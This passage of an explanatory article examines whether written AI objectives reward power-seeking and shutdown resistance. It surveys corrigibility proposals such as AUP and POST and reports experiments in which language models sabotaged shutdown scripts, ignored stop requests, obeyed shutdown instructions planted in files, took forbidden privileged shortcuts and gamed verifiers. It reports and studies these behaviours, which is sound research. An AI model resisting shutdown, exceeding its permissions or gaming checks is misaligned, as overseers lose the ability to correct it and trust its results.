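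This fault acts as an unintended survival bonus. An agent that earns points by walking in circles stops earning them when the episode ends, whether it reaches the goal or someone presses a switch. The experiment gave the agent no switch to resist, but the same reward in the warehouse would favour disabling one. A trivial shaping mistake can therefore favour staying on, even when the designer wanted the agent to finish quickly. A good check would catch this mistake. The paper proposes telling the model when an agent gets high reward but rarely succeeds, so that the model can revise the reward.

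A more reliable remedy is to pay the agent only for changes in a score $\Phi$ that measures how promising each state is. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With no discounting, an agent that walks in a circle gains nothing, because the rises and falls in $\Phi$ cancel. This method, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies of the original reward unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to supply $\Phi$. It warns that Eureka and Text2Reward, two well-known systems in which language models write rewards, use more general rewards without this guarantee, so bad model output can change which policy is optimal.

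But the guarantee also preserves any incentive to seek power that the original reward creates. In the undiscounted warehouse example, if $\Phi$ is 0 wherever an episode ends, the shaping terms add $-\Phi(\text{start})$ to both routes, so the detour remains 22 points better. Safe shaping prevents accidental survival bonuses, but it can't make an agent accept shutdown if the original reward favoured resisting it.

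### Rewards from automatic checkers

Developers train many language models with a reward that is even simpler to state. A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem and gives 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by separating accepted answers into correct and incorrect ones. The training objective is the average probability that the program accepts an answer. If the program accepts at least one wrong answer to each problem, a model that always gives those wrong answers gets the maximum reward, as does a model that is always right.

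In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles whose solution is a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A checker that tests only the listed trains will also accept an answer that gives each train's direction separately. Models trained with automatic checkers, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often gave such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which weren't trained this way, didn't. Training one model both ways would isolate the cause better than comparing different models, but the results are consistent with the reward causing the behavior.

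Checkers in ordinary use have similar gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools, and showed that search and simple reinforcement learning could exploit these bugs to earn high reward with few correct answers. Researchers disagree about how much training makes this worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training is robust to a checker's errors and any gaming comes from the starting model, and another in which training amplifies the gaming. Çağatan and Zhao found amplification when they trained smaller models on some of the gridworlds, not including the off-switch environment. The models quickly settled on moves that earned reward and never discovered the safer policy.

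Passing a faulty checker is different from seeking power. A model that answers one question and then stops gains no reward by continuing to run afterwards. But in a long task, someone might interrupt the model before it submits its work. Suppose passing earns a reward of 1, and the model has an 80% chance of passing if it finishes and a 10% chance of being interrupted first. Its expected reward is 0.72. If it could prevent the interruption without harming its work, its expected reward would rise to 0.80. Since extra steps don't reduce the reward, prevention would be optimal even if the chance of interruption were only 1%.

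## Whether a useful objective can be written that does not reward power

An engineer can always write a reward function under which resisting shutdown is a mistake. In the warehouse, a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else makes it optimal for the robot to switch itself off at once, but then it delivers nothing. A suitable reward can also make any other policy optimal if the engineer can specify that policy in advance. Having the robot settle for a good enough total doesn't help much, since the counting results also cover satisficers. A penalty for disabling the switch doesn't discourage the robot from closing the door that people use to reach the switch.

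Researchers have therefore looked for more general ways to remove an agent's reasons for seeking power while keeping it useful. A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows one obstacle. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the theorem's setting, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from its later choices, and cares about tampering with the button only for the results. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably tries to press the button if it prefers what it expects afterwards. It avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent between the two prospects. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley calls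 this indifference a "knife edge" because the smallest improvement to either prospect ends it.

### Paying the robot for being interrupted

One approach aims for the knife edge directly, by paying the agent whatever an interruption costs it. In the two-route example, the detour past the switch was worth $G-6$. Suppose the engineer pays the robot $G-2$ when someone stops it on the direct route, where it has lost 2 points by then. The direct route is then worth

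$$\tfrac12(G-4)+\tfrac12\bigl(-2+(G-2)\bigr)=G-4,$$

which is 2 points better than the detour whatever the value of $G$. The probability of interruption no longer matters either, because the robot ends up with $G-4$ in both cases.

In this example, the reward for being interrupted can be slightly too low without making it worthwhile for the robot to disable the switch, because the detour takes two extra steps. If people interrupt the robot with probability $q$, the direct route remains better as long as the shortfall is less than $2/q$ points, or 4 points when $q$ is one half. If disabling the switch took no extra steps, any shortfall would make it worthwhile. Too large a reward can lead the robot to interrupt itself. The right amount is what the robot would otherwise have received from that point on, which is $G-2$ after two steps but only $G-4$ at the start. If the engineer gives $G-2$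 whenever the interruption happens and the robot can reach its own switch, its best policy is to press the switch before setting off.

Stuart Armstrong proposed a general version in 2015. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes it as varying a correcting term in the agent's utility function so that staying on and shutting down always have the same expected utility. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which belongs to the same line of work, proves that an agent accepts correction in a broad range of model universes. The proof requires the universe to satisfy a constraint, and it assumes that the agent leaves its reward function unchanged whenever doing so is among its best actions. Without this tie-breaking rule, the agent might replace its reward function with an equivalent one, which would complicate the proof.

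An exactly compensated robot neither gains nor loses by being interrupted, and this makes it less useful. Suppose there is also a three-step shortcut on which someone always stops the robot after the first step. The robot would lose 1 point and then receive the $G-2$ it would have earned by continuing, for a total of $G-3$. This is more than it earns on the direct route, so the best policy is to take the shortcut and never deliver a parcel. The robot also gains nothing by reporting a broken switch, because its expected total is the same whether or not the switch works. Hudson's 2025 proposal has a similar aim. It alters the training environment so that agents act as if they could reject shutdown requests without penalty, but accept a request once someone makes it. Cullen and colleagues count it among only three proposals for shutdownable agents that have experimental support.

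### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, doesn't need a list of switches and doors. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it for designers who expect to get the reward function wrong and want to be able to correct it later. The designer gives the agent a task reward $R$ and some auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most the agent could earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

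$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The sum in the numerator measures how far the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a machine or gaining control of it changes the agent's ability to pursue many of these goals. The designer sets the strength of the penalty with $\lambda$.

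Turner and his coauthors generated the auxiliary reward functions at random. Random reward functions are a poor guide to the ones people write, but here they are used only to measure what an agent can do, and they work fairly well for that. In one of the tests, five were enough to prevent the side effect. On AXRP, Turner said he had no formal explanation for this in 2019, and that he wrote the paper on optimal policies to find one.

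Turner and colleagues proved that a standard learning method converges when it uses this reward, but not that the resulting policy is safe. They tested the reward in five small gridworlds, where the agent could get a crate stuck in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, break a rescued vase by putting it back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. In the off-switch test, the agent couldn't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best result was for it to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

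| Penalty | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| None | Crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP, looking several steps ahead | None |
| AUP, comparing only the next action | Off-switch |
| AUP, counting only lost abilities | Off-switch |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |

A penalty that counts only lost abilities doesn't deter an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent does nothing, it is switched off and can't achieve anything. Compared with that, disabling the switch increases its abilities, so the agent isn't penalized. The full version also penalizes gains, which makes it a penalty on acquiring power.

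Comparing only the next action also fails, because an agent that does nothing now may still be able to disable the switch later. Suppose the one auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on, the discount rate is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch now, it can earn 250 in total. If it does nothing now, it can still earn 249 by disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the real difference between staying on and being off is about 250. Looking further ahead fixes this by comparing disabling the switch with doing nothing until the shutdown happens.

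The other failures come from the baseline, which is the course of events the penalty compares an action with. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that would have happened anyway, such as a pallet moving along. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own success. In the vase test, an agent with this second baseline rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

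Comparing with doing nothing from now on avoids both problems but creates another. In Victoria Krakovna's example, a robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will then break a vase inside unless the robot closes the door. Doing nothing would let the vase break, so the objective penalizes closing the door as a change. Turner said that he had no clean way to fix this while keeping the benefits of the baseline. He also expects trouble wherever an agent has to make irreversible choices quickly. A car at full speed, for instance, cannot safely do nothing.

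The penalty also has to stay in proportion to the task reward. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses every auxiliary ability. The net reward for finishing is therefore $1-\lambda$, which is about a third of the original reward at the default $\lambda$ of 0.67. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes. If a designer multiplies the task reward by 50, the penalty becomes 50 times weaker relative to the reward unless $\lambda$ rises by the same factor. This matters because designers often make the task reward large compared with the penalties for what can go wrong.

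AUP also works in larger environments. Turner reports in his dissertation that it avoided side effects in SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns on a grid grow and die by simple rules. It did so with little extra computation and without making the agent worse at its task. Turner said on the podcast that a single auxiliary goal was enough, and that the AUP agent sometimes earned more task reward than an agent trained on the task alone. These tests measured damage to the surroundings, not resistance to shutdown, so the small off-switch gridworld is more direct evidence about power. Turner writes in the dissertation that it offers no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

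*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with one that a program adjusts as the agent operates, and replaces the auxiliary values with other kinds of score. The method has guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that hold for a finite amount of data. Such guarantees are useful for broken vases, which people can count and learn from, but less useful for an agent that might take control permanently, because by then nobody can adjust $\lambda$. Turner also worried on AXRP that if firms could set how much impact their systems may have, competition would push them to set it higher, and he expected some of them to go too far.

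### An agent that cares about one session

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to have no use for outside power, so that no penalty is necessary. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises its reward for the current episode only, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. By the time the agent's actions can affect the world outside, the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards, so taking over a power station afterwards would not increase them.

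The confinement matters as much as the short horizon. An agent with an internet connection and hour-long episodes might gain a lot by seizing control of its reward within the hour.

The safety proof has to address the possibility that the agent comes to believe its reward depends on events outside the room. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and acts on the most probable one, and some models that fit everything it has seen include this dependence. In one such model, the reward is the number in a computer log after the door opens, which someone outside could alter. An agent that believed this would have a reason to influence people outside. Cohen and colleagues make models less probable the more memory they use, and they assume that an accurate model of this dangerous kind always needs more memory than a correct model of the world. Under that assumption, they prove that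 a severe enough memory penalty brings the probability that the agent eventually stops using dangerous models for good as close to 1 as desired.

They also prove that the agent becomes useful, in that it earns at least about as much reward per episode in the long run as a human mentor would. The agent sometimes hands control to the mentor and learns from what the mentor does. It hands over control less often as it expects to learn less from doing so.

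Cohen and colleagues have thin evidence for the memory assumption. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those for larger environments used more memory. This suggests that modelling a bigger system usually takes more memory, but the proof needs every sufficiently accurate dangerous model to be the one that uses more memory. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and they offer only informal reasons for expecting the agent to be safe before then. They call the algorithm "wildly intractable", so nobody can run it.

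Confinement limits the agent's uses. It can answer questions and propose plans, but it can't deliver parcels. Its reward also depends on convincing the operator, who may not notice a mistake. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent, in a later episode, for the best argument against its earlier proposal. They also consider whether the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside the room unless he gives it a high reward. They answer that it can affect the outside world only through him, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. That works for a threat he recognises. He may still cause harm by carrying out a plan whose dangers he can't see, although the agent gains nothing from making a convincing plan harmful.

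A time limit can also be part of the objective. Dalrymple proposed in 2022 to give agents utility functions that cover only the time up to some date, so that they prefer to shut down after it. This removes the incentive for plans whose benefits come too late, just as a five-step limit made the detour pointless in the warehouse, but leaves the incentive for any plan whose benefits come in time.

### Making shutdown the goal

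The reward for being off can be useful if people control when the agent gets it. The designers make shutdown the agent's final goal and agree to switch it off once it has done some work. Martin, Everitt and Hutter explored this idea in 2016, and the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defended it in 2025. The idea is attractive because an agent that escaped its designers' control would turn itself off.

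However, work is only one way for the robot to bring about shutdown. Suppose it gets 50 points for being switched off and loses 1 for each step, and the engineers will switch it off after it delivers ten parcels, which takes 40 steps. Delivering the parcels earns it a net 10 points. If it can reach its own switch in five steps, going there earns it a net 45. The engineers therefore have to keep the switch out of its reach, and the robot has a strong incentive to get access to it.

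The robot could also make people want to press the switch. If blocking a fire exit would get it switched off within three steps, blocking the exit is worth 47 points. The engineers could remove this incentive by refusing to switch off a robot that misbehaves, but that is when they most need to switch it off. Rewarding an agent for every hour it spends switched off would also give it a reason to prevent people from ever turning it back on, which could take considerable power. A single reward at shutdown avoids this problem.

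Thornley thinks shutdown-seeking agents are unlikely to be very useful. But they could be useful if people can reliably withhold shutdown until the work is finished. The designers would then depend on keeping control of something the agent badly wants, which is the kind of control they were worried about losing. Shutdown-seeking isn't among the three proposals for which Cullen and colleagues found experimental support.

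### No preference about how long to run

Thornley's own proposal avoids the knife edge by dropping the assumption, used in the theorems about shutdown, that the agent can rank every pair of options. He calls a possible "life" of the agent, up to shutdown, a trajectory. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random.

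In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores for the three flavours can represent these choices, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint. A POST agent chooses between long and short lives in the same way, except that no improvement to either one, however large, makes the agent prefer it.

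Most real choices leave some chance of shutdown at every moment, so the agent has to compare gambles. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead to a rule called Neutrality+. If options $X$ and $Y$ both allow the same finite set $L$ of lengths, the agent chooses $X$ whenever

$$\sum_{l\in L}E_l(X)\;>\;\sum_{l\in L}E_l(Y),$$

where $E_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the agent runs for length $l$. The formula leaves out how probable each length is. Suppose a robot will be switched off either at noon or in the evening, and can spend some of its time tampering with the switch.

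| Choice | If off at noon | If off in the evening | Expected points | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 points (50% likely) | 30 points (50% likely) | 20 | 40 |
| Tamper with it | 8 points (10% likely) | 28 points (90% likely) | 26 | 36 |

An agent that maximises expected points tampers with the switch, because it will probably run until the evening. One that follows Neutrality+ does not, because tampering loses it 2 points whether or not it runs until the evening. It acts roughly as a person might if they were certain they could not influence when they will die.

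The rule stops the robot from tampering with the switch only when tampering would lose it points. It also doesn't prevent other kinds of power-seeking. If the robot could take another robot's battery and earn 15 points by noon or 45 by the evening, the sum would be 60, and it would take the battery. Thornley argues that an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible for each length of life would let people switch it off, but POST doesn't make it indifferent to the resources it could turn into paperclips before then.

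POST similarly gives no guarantee against building successors, as one reply concedes in the discussion of a later version of the experimental work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. A POST agent would make new agents if doing so looked worthwhile for each possible trajectory length. The reply argues that exact copies would be as neutral about shutdown as the original, and that an agent that wanted capable successors without this neutrality would probably have to train them, which is difficult and easier for people to notice. It also argues that a POST agent wouldn't give up anything to hide its actions in order to postpone shutdown. The agent might still do so for another reason, for instance if people would otherwise take away its resources.

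### What training for neutrality has achieved

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a written reward function, called DReST, to train simple gridworld agents to satisfy POST. An agent plays many rounds in the same small environment, where it can collect coins and can press a button that postpones shutdown. In round $i$, it earns

$$\delta^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

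for a coin of value $c$. Here $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of the length it has chosen, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $a$ is how often it has already chosen this length, and $\delta$ is a constant below 1. With two lengths and $\delta=0.9$, an agent that chose the long life in both of the first two rounds has its third-round reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again, and by about 1.11 if it switches to the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as that length allows. Thornley and colleagues proved that every optimal policy has both properties.

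This theorem shows that people can write a reward function that does not reward one narrow kind of power. Designers wrote the function explicitly and for a purpose, and no optimal policy under it prefers a longer life. However, the theorem applies only to simple, deterministic environments and doesn't cover the gambles to which Neutrality+ applies.

Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, many of them rotated or shifted copies of each other, and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality on a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 with one training algorithm, equivalent to a split of about 79% to 21%, and 0.77 with another. Agents trained on the ordinary coin reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose,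 against 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting, since the ordinary agents did better on the training gridworlds.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it a chance to influence a human overseer to run for longer. It did so in 47% of cases, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward. That is a large drop, but a model that had merely learned to choose at random would get a similar score.

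The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. It gave two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 500 written scenarios in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each particular length. Training included no such scenarios, yet it lowered the average probability of interfering with shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Random choice can't explain this, because Llama moved further from 50% and Qwen fell well below it. Before training, interfering was the most likely choice in more than half of the scenarios, and afterwards in fewer than 1%.

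A 30% probability of interfering is still far from the theory's prediction that the agent never interferes at a cost. If each opportunity were independent, a model that interfered 30% of the time would have an 83% chance of interfering at least once in five opportunities. The two models also learned different things. Qwen interfered when doing so improved the score for each length, and was close to indifferent when it made no difference. Llama often avoided interfering even when interference was better for every length, so it had learned something closer to a general reluctance to interfere.

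Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness misses a loss that POST causes. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life, or press a button and collect 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for a life of the same length. The loss grows without limit as more coins are added to the long life. Thorstad calls such a loss a "safety tax".

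Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They could reply that agents outside a gridworld would seldom have to pick a length at random, because nearly every action would leave some chance of every length, and Neutrality+ would then determine their choice. They plan to test whether such agents are useful in the ordinary sense. Even so, a drawback would remain, because Neutrality+, taken literally, gives a robot no reason to spend a single step avoiding a fall that would destroy it, unless the fall would also damage something it values.

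### When gaining power would be the right thing to do

These methods restrain an agent whether its aims are good or bad. Suppose the objective of a hospital's AI system captured human values exactly. The system could treat more patients with more computing power and none while switched off, so its best policy might well include acquiring computers and staying on. That policy would be power-seeking by the definitions of Turner and Tarsney, but not harmful. An exact objective would also include people's wish to stay in control, which would rule out some ways of gaining power. It would rule out all of them only if people valued control above everything the power could achieve. Thorstad makes the related objection to POST that longer lives are often better than shorter ones, because an agent can go on doing good.

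An agent can also do harm without gaining any power, like the car whose reward favoured a drive that was certain to end in a crash. Removing the incentive to seek power would not improve that reward. So proving whether an objective rewards power is not enough to establish whether it is dangerous.

For this reason, Thorstad thinks that the usual statement of the shutdown problem asks for too much, because humanity's survival only requires an agent to shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He compares such an agent to his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that can change what an agent prefers, since the people making it have probably noticed something wrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this idea in 2017 as the "off-switch game".

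For example, suppose that continuing to run the hospital system does 10 units of good if it is working properly and 1,000 units of harm if it isn't. The system should stop when its estimate of the probability of a fault is above about 1%. At 0.1%, it keeps running. If an urgent request from the staff raises the estimate to 5%, stopping becomes its best choice, even though its objective doesn't mention a switch.

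This approach depends on the system being unsure whether it is working properly and whether its objective is correct. If it is certain of both, it learns nothing from a request to stop, and it stops only if it gives enough weight to the staff's wishes for their own sake. Carrying on may be harmless if the objective is correct, but an equally certain system with a bad objective would also carry on, and the staff might be unable to tell the two apart. Turner and colleagues also point out that the approach has to assume a correct description of the possible human reward functions, as Ryan Carey showed in 2018. AUP doesn't need that assumption.

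Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He offers the comparison of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. The comparison is reassuring only if training makes artificial agents care somewhat about people's wishes. Thornley designed POST for the case in which it doesn't. He regards POST as a third line of defence that might hold if both full alignment and a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown failed. He expects it to be easier to train because it is simple and doesn't depend on complicated human preferences. Cullen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis they have yet to test.

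How much performance is worth giving up for such a backstop depends on how likely the other defences are to fail. Suppose POST reduces the value of what an agent achieves by a tenth, and a successful resistance to shutdown would do harm a thousand times as great as that value without POST. Using POST is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than 0.01 percentage points.

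## What agents trained on written objectives have done

A language-model agent has two kinds of written objective, the rewards developers train it on and the instructions users give it, such as a request to fix a bug. Since 2025, researchers have put such agents in situations where staying switched on or gaining access to something would help them carry out their instructions. These experiments are more relevant to the chess and coffee examples than to the counting theorems, because each uses a known objective without shuffling its rewards.

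### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known experiment in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen leading models request and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

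Staying on helped the models achieve the prompt's objective of providing answers, and the prompt gave them no reason to value being shut down. Omohundro's argument therefore predicts that a capable agent with that objective would resist shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell sharply to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

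Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour. They told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to request problems. None of the models then resisted, even when told that a more capable system would replace them, the version in which a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most.

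A participant in a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's prompt, which told the model to allow shutdown even if it hadn't finished, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's own test. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted, though with 100 runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

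Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning can both be part of the explanation. Suppose a model gives finishing the problems a weight of 1 and obeying the shutdown message a weight of $c$. It disables the script if $c$ is below 1. An unclear prompt leaves $c$ uncertain, and a clear one raises it above 1. On this account, DeepMind's prompt worked by supplying a goal that the original prompt left out or underweighted. The result supports both Thorstad's point that an agent's other goals can outweigh its reasons for staying on and Omohundro's prediction that agents will resist shutdown when their objectives don't include such goals.

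Thorstad draws a more reassuring conclusion, noting that the experiment involved no significant harm, was one study of one task, and found a problem largely with Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 holds only for prompts that asked the models to comply with shutdown. Without that request, three of the most capable models resisted shutdown nearly every time, and an engineer who hasn't thought about shutdown won't include that request.

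### Requests to stop work

Later tests found much lower rates of resistance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. It used 50 recordings from each of three sources: the coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and real conversations between developers and coding agents. With six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, this made 63,000 tests across the seven models. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

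The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developer conversations. These figures include replies that only asked for a delay. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Continuing would have helped with the assigned work, and some models gave that as their reason. Between 12% and 26% of the replies that failed to stop put the task first, depending on the source of the recordings. For example, Kimi K3 responded to a budget warning by deciding to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In all three settings, models failed to stop least often when the request said that the task had been cancelled. This is what one would expect if models keep going for the sake of the task, since finishing a cancelled task achieves nothing. The evidence is modest,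 because the six wordings of the request also differed in other ways. In a separate run without signatures, models failed to stop least often when a human overseer called an emergency halt.

The run without signatures also shows why an agent that fails to stop isn't always seeking power. The table compares results on Terminal-Bench. The last column covers tests in which the researchers hid a shutdown request, which the agent should not have obeyed, in a file or search result that it read during its work.

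| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

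Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests to stop but stopped every time it could check a signature, which looks like caution about who was giving the order. Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every case. In the developer conversations, 61% of the replies that failed to stop came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine.

An agent could pass all these tests and still resist shutdown by persuading its operator never to request it. Biyani and colleagues point out that such an agent would count as fully compliant.

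### Making the shortcut useful or useless

The instrumental argument predicts that agents will seek resources or control when these help with the task, and not otherwise. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Instrumental Choices* by changing how useful a shortcut was. In one of their seven tasks, an agent has to keep its team's budget shortage from slowing down a cloud service. It can scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other tasks let the agent disable shutdown controls or use an account with more privileges than its own.

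Ten models did each task three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the results for six of the versions, with 210 runs in each.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | 4 |
| Forbidden by a vague policy, useful | 14 |
| Forbidden, useful, task described as critical | 4 |
| Permitted, useful | 17 |
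| Permitted, useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, useful, official route blocked | 37 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two permitted versions, because their rules were the same. The agent rarely took the shortcut in the version where it didn't help. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, and in most of the cases the researchers audited, the agent had tried that route before taking the shortcut. Both results support the argument from useful means.

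The same experiment also supports the sceptics. Even with the official route blocked, the models did not use the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, although some may have failed to find a way to use it. Describing the task as critical made no difference. An agent that weighed the task against the rules should have broken them more often when the task mattered more, but with only four cases in each version, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

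Models also differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. When faced with the same budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that finance would reconcile the transfer later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Task designers may therefore be able to prevent many shortcuts by making an honest failure acceptable.

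### Whether training on rewards adds the tendency

The experiments described so far tested finished models, so they can't show whether training on written rewards made shortcuts or resistance more likely. Yufei He and colleagues studied this question in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) by comparing language models trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. They built a benchmark of 76 tasks on which a model can describe actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour or deceiving people. Finished models also differ in their data, size and safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward.

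Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, reduced this problem by testing one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 tasks at 16 stages of its training. The model's developers have released copies saved during training. It first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally trains on automatically checked problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply showed the behaviour the task was designed to detect.

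| Stage | Replies showing the behaviour, of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checked answers | 35 | 46.1% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The final model therefore showed less of this behaviour than the model that had only imitated examples. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell between these two stages, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

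The written objective rewarded correct answers, and more power would have done little to help the model produce them. A model solving an equation has no use for extra money and usually has nobody to deceive. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models seek power whatever the reward. It fits Ngo's view that the outcome depends on what training develops. It provides little evidence about long tasks in which an agent could score higher by getting more access.

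The peak at step 200 is also less certain than it looks, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the replies at that step, compared with 88% for the final model. The benchmark measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, and some of its prompts invite the behaviour. One asks a model organising a climate conference to include any steps that people might not immediately notice. Alparslan and colleagues also limited the length of replies, which could lower the later figures if the model had learned to reason for longer before describing what it would do.

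### The Hugging Face incident

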